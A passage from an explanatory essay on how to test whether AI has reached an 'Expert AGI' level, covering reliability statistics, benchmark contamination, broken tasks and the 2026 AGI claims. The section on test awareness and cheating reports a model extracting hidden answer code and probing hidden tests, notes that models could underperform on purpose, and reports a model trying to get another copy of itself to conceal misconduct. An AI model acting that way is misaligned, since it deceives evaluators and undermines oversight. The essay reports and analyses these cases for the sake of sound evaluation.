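Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant chance of failure would predict. One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had varying results on the rest.

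This limits the value of trying again. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance on each of the variable tasks, and a perfect checker picks out any correct attempt. With one attempt per task, the agent succeeds on 50% of all tasks (1/3 + 1/6). Five attempts raise that to about 66%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 67%, because the agent cannot do a third of the tasks. An employer would gain more from knowing in advance which tasks those are, but Kirgis and colleagues found in other tests that the best models are still poor at predicting when they have succeeded.

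The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. All three measured 80% horizons in the table fall within this range, so a small change in an agent's results could move its horizon by a large factor, and the difference between 20 and 27 minutes may mean very little.

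### What later models show about reliability

Horizons have grown a great deal since Opus 4.5. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, and too few hard ones remained to find its limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

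METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same while the gap in hours widens. At the ratio measured for Opus 4.5, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about 67 minutes. An 80% horizon of one 40-hour week would require a 50% horizon of roughly 430 hours, or more than ten working weeks. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, it would take about 21 months to grow from 12 hours to 430.

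The trend probably does not apply to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it doesn't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than projections from METR's chart. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the original tasks rarely involve penalties for a single mistake, limited resources or other agents, all of which are common in real jobs. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

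Even an 80% success rate is low for much professional work. If a project consists of ten tasks and each has an independent 80% chance of success, the project succeeds 11% of the time. For the project to succeed 80% of the time, each task needs a success rate of about 98%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives an implausibly short horizon of seven seconds, so reliability at that level needs its own test.

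One newer test counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all five attempts. The questions require the model to find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as California's spending on medical transport. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly all five times. If all the questions were equally hard for the model and its errors were independent, it would be right on 91% of single attempts. Someone who asks the same kind of question every day would find the model much less dependable than an ordinary average would suggest.

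A fair standard for Expert reliability has to allow for the mistakes people make. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR's task lengths use only the times of people who succeeded. A task that "takes eight hours" may therefore be one that many professionals failed. If 60% of them complete it, a system with a 60% success rate matches their average, though it might look unreliable against a target of 80%. METR's participants were also new to each task, whereas an experienced employee already knows the project. To place a system at the 90th percentile, testers would have to give experienced professionals the same series of assignments, record their failures as well as their times, and find the success rate that the best tenth of them reach.

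## Whether a test can verify the level

Even a very large test covers only some of the tasks a system might be given, so it is easier to reject a claim of Expert AGI than to confirm one. Morris and colleagues say that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to rule out a level. No finite number of passes can prove that a system has reached the level, because a system that has drafted a thousand good contracts might still overlook a contradiction in the next one.

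Morris and colleagues would accept passes on most of a broad benchmark instead of proof, assuming that any undiscovered failures are too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, they propose a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for generating and accepting new tasks. They would include open-ended and interactive tasks, which are hard to mark but probably closer to real life than ordinary test questions. They also lean towards testing dangerous skills such as deception, because most of these have legitimate uses, but they warn that a public test could help malicious people train systems in these skills.

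The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a test in which a judge chooses and designs several days of work for an AI system or a skilled professional. The participant gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software, and is not told about the job in advance. For example, the judge might train the participant as a call centre operator and then have it take calls, with continuing feedback. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

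This test would measure learning and performance together, on work the developer couldn't prepare for. But one job is a tiny sample of what people do, and matching "a skilled human" is closer to the Competent level than to Expert. To test for the Expert level, judges would have to set many jobs and rank the system against many workers in each.

### How many tasks are enough

A system that fails a fraction *f* of all tasks has a (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰ chance of passing 100 random ones, which is about 5% when *f* is 3%. So testers who see 100 passes out of 100 can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 3%, but not that it is zero. The failures may also be concentrated in one kind of work. If bookkeeping makes up 3% of all tasks, a system that can't do any bookkeeping but can do everything else has about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

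If a system passes 60 out of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely supports the claim that it can do "most" tasks. The next table shows how many passes would give 95% confidence that the true pass rate is above a required minimum.

| Share of all tasks required | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 59 of 100 |
| More than 75% | 83 of 100 |
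| More than 90% | 96 of 100 |
| More than 99% | 299 of 299 |

These figures assume that each task is independent evidence. If testers instead take ten tasks from each of ten professions, a system that fails one legal task is more likely to fail the other nine. With a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same profession, the 100 tasks give as much information as 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 27 independent ones. The interval for 60 passes then widens to between about 41% and 79%. Each pass at Level 3 also depends on a human baseline, which has its own sampling error.

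The calculations also require a random sample from a defined population. A pollster can draw names from a list of voters, but there is no such list of the tasks that make up general intelligence. Testers could sample from a catalogue of occupations, much as OpenAI chose 44 for GDPval. That would leave out abilities people aren't paid to use, and Morris and colleagues want a definition of AGI to cover those too. The result would also depend on whether testers weighted tasks equally or by the hours people spend on them.

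Adding tasks to a living benchmark does not produce a random sample either. Testers who want to find a system's weaknesses will look for tasks it fails, and the more of them they find, the lower its score will be. Humanity's Last Exam similarly rejected questions that leading models could answer. Choosing tasks this way is good for discovering an ordinary task that a system can't do, but poor for estimating what share of tasks it can do. Testers therefore need a random sample from a stated population for the estimate and a separate, open-ended search for failures.

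### Would one general factor help?

Testers would need far fewer tasks if performance on some tasks reliably predicted performance on the rest. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for such a pattern in the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

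Among the 19 models with scores on all five of Krakauer's core benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which by itself makes scores rise together. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77%.

The factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released over the next six months, and 64% among those released later, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer cautions that it can't confirm a change statistically.

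Even a strong factor gives only rough predictions. If it explains 77% of the variation in a benchmark's scores, the typical error in predicting a model's score is √0.23, or 0.48 standard deviations. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions would typically be off by about 5 points, and about one in twenty would be off by more than 9. Errors of that size could easily change whether a system appears to be above or below a threshold.

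A bigger problem is that the factor reflects only differences between models on the tasks they took, so the analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*, so comparing the two would reveal nothing about that ability. Krakauer's core benchmarks cover general knowledge, two kinds of mathematics, programming and science. A high score on some of them may predict a high score on the others, but it isn't evidence that a model can learn a job over several months or reassure a frightened patient. The factor also compares models only with each other, so it can't place any of them at a human percentile.

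### Contamination

A pass means little if the system has already seen the answer. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was especially vulnerable because it drew on public software projects that many AI developers use as training data. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5 each task and its official solution, then had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized.

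All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original solution or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number, and included the correct line numbers. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the researchers considered almost impossible. In one case its reasoning included a setting that was missing from the task description but appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can simply subtract the effect from their scores.

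Memorised answers can raise a score substantially. A system that would solve 60% of unfamiliar tasks, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, will score 25% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%. If the human participants haven't seen the answers, the system's percentile among them will also be too high.

OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately, as they did for GDPval, although this takes much more work than collecting existing tasks. If test material has to be public, test makers can protect it with a password or include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the material and remove it from training data. Forecasting tournaments keep answers out of training data altogether, because they ask about events that haven't happened yet.

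Keeping a test's tasks private protects it only from developers who can't see them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the mathematics questions, owns them, and has the questions and solutions for all but 50. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model on them, but its models' FrontierMath scores would be stronger evidence if the company had no access to the answers.

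### Faulty questions

Failing a task counts against a system only if the task is sound. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

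An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the test. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither count includes faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

Three of the four main faults can make good work fail. Some instructions omit a requirement, some point to the wrong solution, and some automatic tests require details that are not in the instructions. The fourth fault is a test that checks too little, so incomplete work can pass. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Passing them is not good evidence of skill, because the model may have benefited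 from a weak test or already known a detail missing from the instructions.

FrontierMath had similar flaws, although expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed its questions. When Epoch AI had a random sample of questions reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the questions. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revised version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the questions. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 questions and removed another 7.

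Faulty questions are especially misleading when combined with contamination. If a test requires a function to have a particular name that the instructions don't give, an excellent engineer will probably fail, while a model that has seen the solution can pass. OpenAI found evidence that this happened on SWE-bench Verified. A ranking against people can therefore put a model that has memorized solutions above engineers who are better at the work.

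Checking questions once, before release, isn't enough. Three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but when OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, it found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole test. Testers should have several professionals attempt each task without seeing the answer, and investigate any task that strong participants fail. They should also investigate some of the passes, since nobody will complain about grading that is too lenient. When they correct a question, they have to rescore every system and person.

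### Tuning to a test

A developer can also adapt a system to a test without training it on the answers. Ng argues that this happens with nearly all current benchmarks because their questions are fixed in advance and teams use the scores to decide what to change. He gives no measurements, but the effect of choosing between versions is easy to calculate.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on the same 100 tasks, and each version would pass 80% of all tasks of that kind. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who announces only the best score can expect to report about 87%. Versions of one system usually make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce the exaggeration but not remove it.

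Tuning the software around a model can have a much larger effect, as the Duke University harness did on one ARC-AGI-3 game but not on another. A tester who saw only the first result would have misjudged the model's ability to learn new games.

The best check is to give the system new tasks, equally difficult and drawn from the same population, and let it attempt them once after its developer has stopped changing it. If the score falls from 80% on 200 old tasks to 65% on 200 new ones, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 6 to 24 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. It could come from tuning, contamination or both, but only the new score matters for a rating. The testers then have to retire the new tasks or keep them secret, which makes a regularly updated benchmark expensive to maintain.

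### Test awareness and cheating

A model may recognise when it is being tested. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that the model showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about its test environment. METR didn't measure how much this affected the results. In principle, a model could check its work more carefully during a test than in ordinary use and be rated higher than its everyday work deserves. It could also hold back and be rated too low.

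Testers can reduce the first risk by making tasks look like ordinary work and comparing the results with a sample of the system's work for users. Detecting deliberate underperformance is harder, because a system that can't do a task and one that deliberately fails it can get the same low score.

Cheating measurably affected the same evaluation, in which METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

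| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. This may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model the same credit for finding the answer as for doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a reliable measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

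A claim about Level 3 could depend on the same choice. If a system honestly passes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and cheats on 30, its pass rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Exploiting a test can take considerable skill, but it is a different skill from the one being tested. For a rating, testers should count cheating as failure, publish the other two figures as well, and repeat the affected tasks after closing the loophole.

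Some loopholes are easy to close. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Testers can delete these histories beforehand. METR believes that the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the instructions should state clearly what isn't allowed.

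A record without cheating is weaker evidence than it seems. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule out such concealment, because testers would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems.

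That kind of access can make testers less independent. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR says that this review didn't change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends recording who wrote a definition of AGI, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it and who can revise the definition. It argues that a financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong, but does make it less suitable as a public standard. The same information is worth recording for any test that certifies an Expert AGI.

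### Work that few people can check

At the Expert level, most people who could judge a system's work are less skilled at the task than the system. This doesn't always matter, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. Software can check a formal proof that took years to find. But an expert reviewing a tax strategy or a plan for a clinical trial may miss an error that only a better expert would notice.

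When reviewers miss errors, they inflate the score. Suppose a system produces sound work on 70 of 100 assignments. If reviewers accept 95% of the sound work and 40% of the flawed work, they will pass 0.95 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 78.5 assignments. Testers can estimate these rates by mixing in work whose quality they know, including some with deliberate mistakes. They can then correct the score: (78.5% − 40%) ÷ (95% − 40%) = 70%.

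The correction works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the system's own. A fluent system may make unusually plausible mistakes, and then the corrected score will still be too high. Reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro audit also disagreed about faults. Engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little and so let incomplete work pass, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

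Testers can judge some work by waiting for the outcome, such as whether a forecast comes true or a drug helps patients. But this can take years, and a good decision may still turn out badly. An Expert rating will therefore be more trustworthy for programming and mathematics than for strategy or research judgement, unless testers can find reviewers who are clearly better than the system.

### The lookup-table objection

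Even a perfectly accurate score might not show that a system is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation on any subject but had no intelligence.

A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block's programmers store every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. They might base the replies on what a particular person would say, such as his Aunt Bertha. The machine then works as follows:

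1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line.
3. The judge replies, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far.
4. The process continues until the hour is over.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because people worked out every reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. A test of learning wouldn't expose the machine either, since the stored conversations would include ones in which the judge teaches a new game and the pupil plays it well.

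Block argues that some ways of producing the right answers, such as replaying stored ones, involve no intelligence. He accepts that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems could be intelligent, even though people built it. He also thinks it would be prejudiced to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours.

Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. If intelligence simply means the capacity to give sensible answers, then one imaginable machine that has this capacity without intelligence refutes the definition. The number of possible conversations may still make the machine impossible to build. Block's example assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the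 universe.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived the argument in a 2026 comment on Daily Nous, in response to Chen and colleagues' claim that current language models have general intelligence. He wrote that a large enough lookup table could do any task with typed inputs and outputs, yet no one would call it intelligent.

Morris and colleagues could accept all of this, because their levels describe only what a system can do. If Block's lookup-table machine existed and performed well enough across the required tasks, it would be an Expert AGI. The example refutes only the further inference that an Expert AGI must be intelligent in the way people are. Morris and colleagues allow that research into the inner workings of models could eventually make processes measurable too, and that such measures might be relevant to later definitions.

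How a system gets its answers still matters to testers who care only about capability, because they want to predict how it will do on tasks they haven't set. A model that has memorised the solutions to a programming test is a small, real version of Block's machine, and its score is little help in predicting how well it will write programs that weren't on the test.

Another reply relies on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that our confidence grows as the evidence accumulates. On this view, the size of the lookup table matters because no physical system could store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so success on a wide range of new tasks is better explained by general methods of solving problems.

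Maudlin agrees that we judge intelligence by inference to the best explanation, but he insists that we use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been making convincing imitations. In the same way, he argues, a good answer from an unaided person is evidence of intelligence, while the same answer from a present-day computer may not be. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. This last point assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

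His advice to use all the available information is sound, and that information can also count in a system's favour. A correct answer is weak evidence if the solution was in the training data, but much stronger evidence if nobody had solved the problem before, as with the Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved. Astra could not have retrieved a solution from memory unless someone had published one that the experts overlooked. Level 3 doesn't depend on whether what Astra did was thinking, which philosophers can still dispute.

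## Claims that the level has been reached

In 2026, four academics argued in detail that AGI had arrived. The head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI said the same that year but gave almost no argument. None of them rated a model on DeepMind's scale, so readers have to infer what each claim would mean for Level 3 (Expert).

### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reach their conclusion in six steps:

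1. People have general intelligence, which means sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth is ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth is strong performance within them. Clear cases show what "sufficient" means: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either. Nor does it require a human kind of mind.
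3. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
4. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. AI systems deserve the same standard.
5. Current models have met the first two of three tiers of evidence, adequate conversation and expert performance.
6. So if individual people have general intelligence, current models have it too.

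The second step is the most persuasive, because every lawyer, chemist and musician would fail a test that demanded mastery of law, chemistry and music. But the conclusion is weaker than the phrase "expert tier" suggests. Somebody who is below average at everything still has general intelligence, so showing that models have it too doesn't show that they outperform nine in ten skilled adults.

The fourth step also obscures the fact that the same evidence can prove less about a model than about a person. We can safely assume that a student who wins an olympiad medal remembers last week's lessons, but we cannot safely assume this of a model that wins one. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence from a model, and doing so need not be a bias in favour of people.

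*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, objects to the question itself. According to the post, human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

### Agency, bodies, mistakes and learning

Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, quotes the article's replies to several objections, and philosophers discuss them in the comments.

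One objection is that present models don't form goals of their own or start work unprompted. Chen and colleagues answer that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and they compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when consulted. Will Conner thinks this dismisses the objection too quickly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Morris and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues about autonomy, which they grade separately. But transferring knowledge to new situations is close to learning new skills, which Level 3 does include, and an oracle's good answers don't show that it can transfer knowledge in this way.

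Other critics say that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this a human-centred bias. They argue that we would credit an alien that spoke to us by radio with intelligence, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his. Daniel Story points out that the article is inconsistent, since it starts from a definition based on the cognitive tasks people can do, then dismisses some of those tasks as too human. Conner adds that Hawking had a body and made his own decisions, and that the serious form of the objection concerns learning from feedback, which a body makes possible. The DeepMind ladder avoids Story's complaint by excluding physical tasks from the start, but Conner's still applies because a system needs some source of feedback to learn a job.

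Chen and colleagues say that hallucination is becoming less common and that people also state false memories with confidence. Elisa Freschi replies that a model's mistakes can be of a completely different kind from a person's. Another reader says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which topics she knows less well, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Human error shows that general intelligence is compatible with mistakes, but it doesn't support a claim to Level 3, which requires a system to outperform nine in ten skilled adults, including at knowing when it might be wrong.

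The last objection is that a language model needs vast quantities of text, whereas a child learns a concept from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a standard plays just as well as one who took a year. Freschi thinks the disparity is too large for this answer, and that the simplest explanation is that babies recognise patterns while models learn through sheer volume of data.

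The chess comparison works for a skill that a system already has, but not for learning, which Level 3 counts as a separate ability. If a test gave everyone a month to learn chess, the player who needs ten years would rank near the bottom. But the objection concerns how much text a developer needs to build a model, and a finished model may learn new things much faster. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels.

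### Replies in print

In the best-known reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a response they published in *Nature*, that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues have replaced this meaning with good results on tests, which developers can train for.

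Appealing to the original meaning of AGI can't settle much, because there were several. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about machines that could take over practical operations from people, and the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed differ on both breadth and performance.

Their argument about process is better, because similar behaviour can have very different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even photographs they had never seen, but few people would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people. In 2025, Quattrociocchi and others had people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The classifications often matched, but when the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

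This is the strongest evidence in the reply, and it doesn't depend on looking inside the models. A test that scored confidence as well as the final classification would have distinguished the two groups. The evidence therefore supports testing more kinds of behaviour, as Morris and colleagues recommend, rather than abandoning behavioural tests.

Other parts of the reply are less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that few firms earn meaningful returns from it. These figures depend on prices, laws and how quickly companies reorganise, so they are weak evidence of what a system can do. The reply also plays down the Erdős problems that AI had solved by then, because some Erdős problems remain open because they are obscure rather than difficult. That may have been fair at the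 time, but Astra later solved two problems that Bloom had chosen because they were significant and difficult.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between language models and people. He argues that we have no complete explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence, but we do have one for language models, because their designers know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism couldn't fully explain.

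No computer could meet that standard. Everything a computer does follows from its program and its inputs, so a machine that did every job better than people would still fail. People can also know the general method without knowing how a model solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

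Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* claim to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. The philosopher Edward Feser also objects to judging intelligence by performance. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he calls the claim's definition circular, since "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence. He also considers it too broad, because a definition based on performance includes mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal includes pyrite. He compares AI to stage magic, whose methods can only produce an imitation, however convincing.

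The circularity is a problem for anyone who wants to prove that models are intelligent, but it matters less for Level 3, which requires a rank on stated tasks. The comparison with magic is also flawed, because checking exposes a conjuror's trick, whereas a proof that passes a proof checker is a proof, whatever produced it. One of Feser's readers asks whether there is any specific behaviour that a machine without real intelligence could never produce. If there is none, Feser's argument makes no difference to a rating.

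Readers of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued about whether models can do more than interpolate, that is, fill gaps between examples they have seen. Several thought that original work requires extrapolation, or going beyond the examples, and that models can't do it. Another reader replied that the distinction fails when each case has very many features. If a new case has 1,000 independent features, each with a 99% chance of falling within the range of earlier examples, all 1,000 will fall within range only about once in 23,000 cases (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Almost every new case therefore counts as extrapolation, including cases that models handle well.

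According to a remark on the same page, models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, apparently because they learn from written judgments, which leave out some of the reasons for the court's decision. If so, a model could rank very highly in a test that compared it with law students but much lower in one that compared it with judges.

### "AGI has arrived"

On 6 September 2026, days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, had already reported a similar announcement in March. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*, Huang had also recently called the term effectively meaningless.

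Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang credited 100,000 of them in his post, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. The critic Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

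On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. Someone who believed that AGI had arrived might well want to slow down too, but Huang promised 400,000 more chips in his post.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative. He called Astra's release the beginning of "the AGI era" and thought people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, quotes this remark in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which compares Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for AGI. The society notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

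Huang and Brockman both have a commercial interest in whether the level has been reached, but that doesn't make them wrong. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem, because without one nobody can check the claim and no later result could count against it.

### What researchers had tested on Astra

The AGI Society holds that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Its comparison separates Astra's results from evidence about other systems.

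Astra's own results include near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and, with OpenAI's memory features, on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation independently measured the ARC-AGI-3 score, but warned that even a perfect score should not by itself count as proof of AGI, because the test was built to measure progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently.

The other results are further from perfect.

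| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working from a command line) | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

None of these scores shows how Astra compares with people. For instance, an experienced office worker might score higher or lower than Astra's 72.6% on a test of computer use.

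The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the older proposals, one of which is Turing's imitation game. Newer models are usually more capable, but GPT-4.5's success in that game depended heavily on its persona prompt, so Astra would not necessarily match it.

The other is the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it originates something that its designers can't explain by its design. The result depends on what counts as an explanation. If Vannacci is right that next-token prediction explains everything a language model does, no language model can pass. But if Bergen is right that researchers don't know how the models' abilities arose, almost any impressive output could qualify. The test works best for programs that their designers understand, and most programs are no longer like that.

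The comparison also covers a result that came mainly from a system other than Astra. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe moving fluids. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to put it into a form that software can check. The proof still needed independent scrutiny when the AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September. Even if the proof is correct, it is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, while a rating on the ladder has to be for one system.

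A reader of Leiter Reports raises the same difficulty more generally, asking what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. The name "Astra" can mean the model alone, the model with memory features, or a product with many tools. That choice made a 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3, so a claim about Astra is incomplete unless the version is specified.

According to the AGI Society, nobody had directly tested Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The Society's list of proposals includes several that involve the physical world, such as Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Those gaps don't affect whether Astra meets Level 3, but the missing evidence on lasting learning and on asking for help does.

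### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

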